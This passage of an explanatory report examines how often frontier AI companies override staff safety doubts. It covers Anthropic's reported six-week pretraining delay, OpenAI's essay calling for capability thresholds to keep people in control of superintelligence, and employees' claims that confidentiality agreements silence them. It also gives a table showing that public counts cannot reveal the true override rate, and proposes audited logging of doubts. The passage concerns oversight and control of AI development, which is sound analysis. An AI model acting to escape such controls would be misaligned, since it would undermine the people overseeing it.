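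Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already mentioned the training delay in the share prospectus it filed on October 26, so the delay can't have been a response to the Axios article. The blog also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but its size is harder to judge. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

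OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. It proposes that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. One way to set the thresholds is by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The company also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). These proposals are for the whole industry, and by early December neither company had said publicly what it would do with the particular models its staff doubted.

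### Why the true rate is unknown

Many doubts never become public. Semafor's *AI workers warn that companies are silencing their concerns* (2024) reports that 13 current and former employees of AI companies wrote in 2024 that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

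Public reports also leave out delays that outsiders never notice, such as when a tester's objection leads a team to spend another week on a model that nobody outside has heard of. They leave out most launches that went well despite staff doubts, too.

The holds that do become public often come from companies that benefit from announcing them. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its training delay made headlines, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Overridden doubts mostly reach the public through leaks. These two routes can work at very different rates, and that makes the count of four and seven almost useless for estimating how often companies override a doubt. Three imaginary industries would all produce it:

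| Doubts overridden | Share that become public | Doubts that led to a hold | Share that become public | True rate of overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 70 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 50 | 8% | 50 | 14% | 50% |
| 200 | 2% | 10 | 70% | 95% |

In each industry, the public learns of four overridden doubts and seven holds. The first row is plausible if leaks are common and small delays are routine. The third row is plausible if employees are afraid to talk and companies publicize nearly every delay. The dismissals at OpenAI make leaks less likely there, but the number of people who spoke to Axios shows that fear has not stopped leaks entirely.

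A company could provide much better evidence of how often it overrides safety concerns by recording every doubt that staff put in writing before a launch, then publishing what it decided and what happened, including when the doubt proved groundless. No frontier AI company appears to do this. An outside assessor with access like METR's at Anthropic could count the doubts and their outcomes without naming anyone. Learning much about rare disasters would take years, but the count could show within a year how often doubts delay a launch.
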